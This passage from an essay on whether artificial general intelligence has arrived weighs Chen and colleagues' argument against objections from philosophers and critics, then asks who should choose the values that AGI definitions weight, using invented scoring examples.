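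The article compares AI with individual people. Nobody knows everything or can do every task, so the article doesn't require that of a machine either. Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, lists its three levels of evidence. At the lowest, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the next, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and shows competent practical and creative reasoning. At the highest, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to the article, the best language models have reached the first two levels, and hardly any human reaches the third.

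The four then argue that AGI doesn't need several things people expect of it. They say it doesn't need a body, because we would call an alien intelligent if it talked to us only by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being unable to move. It doesn't have to set its own goals, since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. They don't require fast learning either, because someone who takes ten years to master chess can end up playing as well as someone who takes one. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site with replies from philosophers, includes several of these passages.

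Each of these arguments removes something from the comparison, and Daniel Story objects that the definition changes along the way. It starts with what humans can do, but when critics say that some of those things involve moving about in the world, Chen and colleagues call this a bias towards humans. In the invented example at the start of this section, leaving out physical activities would by itself raise the system from 46 to 65 per cent.

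A definition of general AI that covers only "cognitive tasks" can justify leaving out lifting a box, but not chopping an onion. The example of Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, is a good reason to give movement little weight in a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a machine that can't cook matches people at what people do.

Will Conner has a similar complaint about goals. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and considers the comparison with an oracle too hasty. Whether this matters depends on which activities are counted. An oracle, which only answers questions, is good enough for filing a tax return, but a parent has to notice that a child is breathing strangely without being asked.

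The point about slow learners is right about chess but doesn't count against Chollet's view. He would agree that the two masters play equally well, but he would expect the faster learner to do better at a game new to both.

Tim Maudlin disputes the evidence rather than the definition. He says that a table listing a good reply to every possible message could hold a conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people by their behaviour and should treat machines the same way. Maudlin replies that we also know other people have human brains, which rightly affects what we conclude. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is normally enough, but a shopper who knew that someone was selling clever imitations would look more closely. The comparison gives a reason to require more tests of a machine than of a person, though it doesn't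 show that language models are imitations.

Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro published a short reply in Nature. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus writes that claims like Chen's confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. In the abstract of their longer version, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, the three accept that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics, so the dispute is about what such successes show. Benchmark scores have risen a good deal since, but that doesn't answer the objection. Better evidence would come from work that nobody had turned into a test beforehand.

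Some of the philosophers disagreed, but Martin Peterson found the article fairly convincing. A blogger replying in *Turing cycles* (2026) thought the question was flawed, because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", and AI has it in one sense but lacks it in another. That seems correct, but the reply doesn't say which sense matters.

### Who should choose?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that research on AI will not settle these choices, because they express values. Philosophers call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is another. A doctor who calls a patient healthy reports facts about the patient's body and implies that its condition is good. Similarly, someone who decides which behaviour counts as intelligent is partly deciding which behaviour is worth having.

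Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find decisions about what to count throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's Charter counts economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. DeepMind's framework of levels leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although these are no harder to test than mental ones. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the slow but general-purpose computer of 1945. They admitted that the models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the essay in effect classed arithmetic and accuracy as less important parts of intelligence without giving a reason.

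Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that even a good definition depends on values. They object to people hiding the choice of values behind technical language, and to experts making it alone. They want the people AI affects to take part in the choice, especially those it is likely to harm. Delay is harmful because institutions start to take a measure for granted once they organise themselves around it.

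One reply is that a stated purpose can settle most of these choices without any debate about what is worth having. A labour ministry that wants to forecast job losses, for example, should include paid work and leave out bedtime stories. It should weight each kind of work by the number of people who do it, and set the bar where employers would start to use a machine instead of a person. It can do all this without deciding whether roofing takes intelligence. If 40 per cent of workers have screen-based jobs and 60 per cent have physical ones, the invented system scores 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10, or 38 per cent.

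An average is the wrong final figure for the ministry's purpose, because an employer whose machine can do 80 per cent of a clerk's tasks may keep the clerk for the rest. The ministry needs to know in how many jobs the machine can do nearly everything. A charity for family carers would use a different list of activities and would care mainly about the system's score of 5 per cent for housework and care.

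This reply works well for the ministry and the charity, but some value judgments remain. Somebody has to decide which forecasts are worth funding, and a government that studies threats to paid jobs but never asks what AI could do for unpaid carers has made a choice about whose problems matter. Values also affect what counts as a good forecast, because no fact about AI determines which mistakes are worse. A ministry that warns of job losses that never come may lead people to retrain for nothing, while one that misses real losses leaves them unprepared.

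Aguilera Briones argues that the strictness of an AGI definition should depend on its purpose. A definition that triggers safety measures should accept some false alarms, because a late warning could be disastrous. A definition that decides whether a company has met a contract should be stricter, because a false alarm would transfer money or rights to the wrong party. So the same system could reasonably count as AGI under a safety rule but not under a contract.

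The announcements of September 2026 had no stated purpose beyond saying that machines had caught up with people, so the reply doesn't help here and the argument from values is at its strongest. If the claim is about people in general, neither an AI company nor its critics have special authority to decide what people do or how much each activity matters. Aguilera Briones wants anyone who proposes a definition to disclose who wrote it, who profits from a "yes", who certifies the result and who may change the rules later. These questions apply to a government's definition as much as to a company's. A bad answer is a reason to ask someone else to apply the definition, though it doesn't make the definition false.

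Evaluators could also ask a random sample of the public to set the weights before anyone tests the system, but people would still disagree. If three panel members gave physical activities 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the weight, the invented system would score 59, 51 and 36 per cent respectively. With the middle weight, the system would pass the 50 per cent mark by one point, and anyone announcing AGI on that basis should report the margin.
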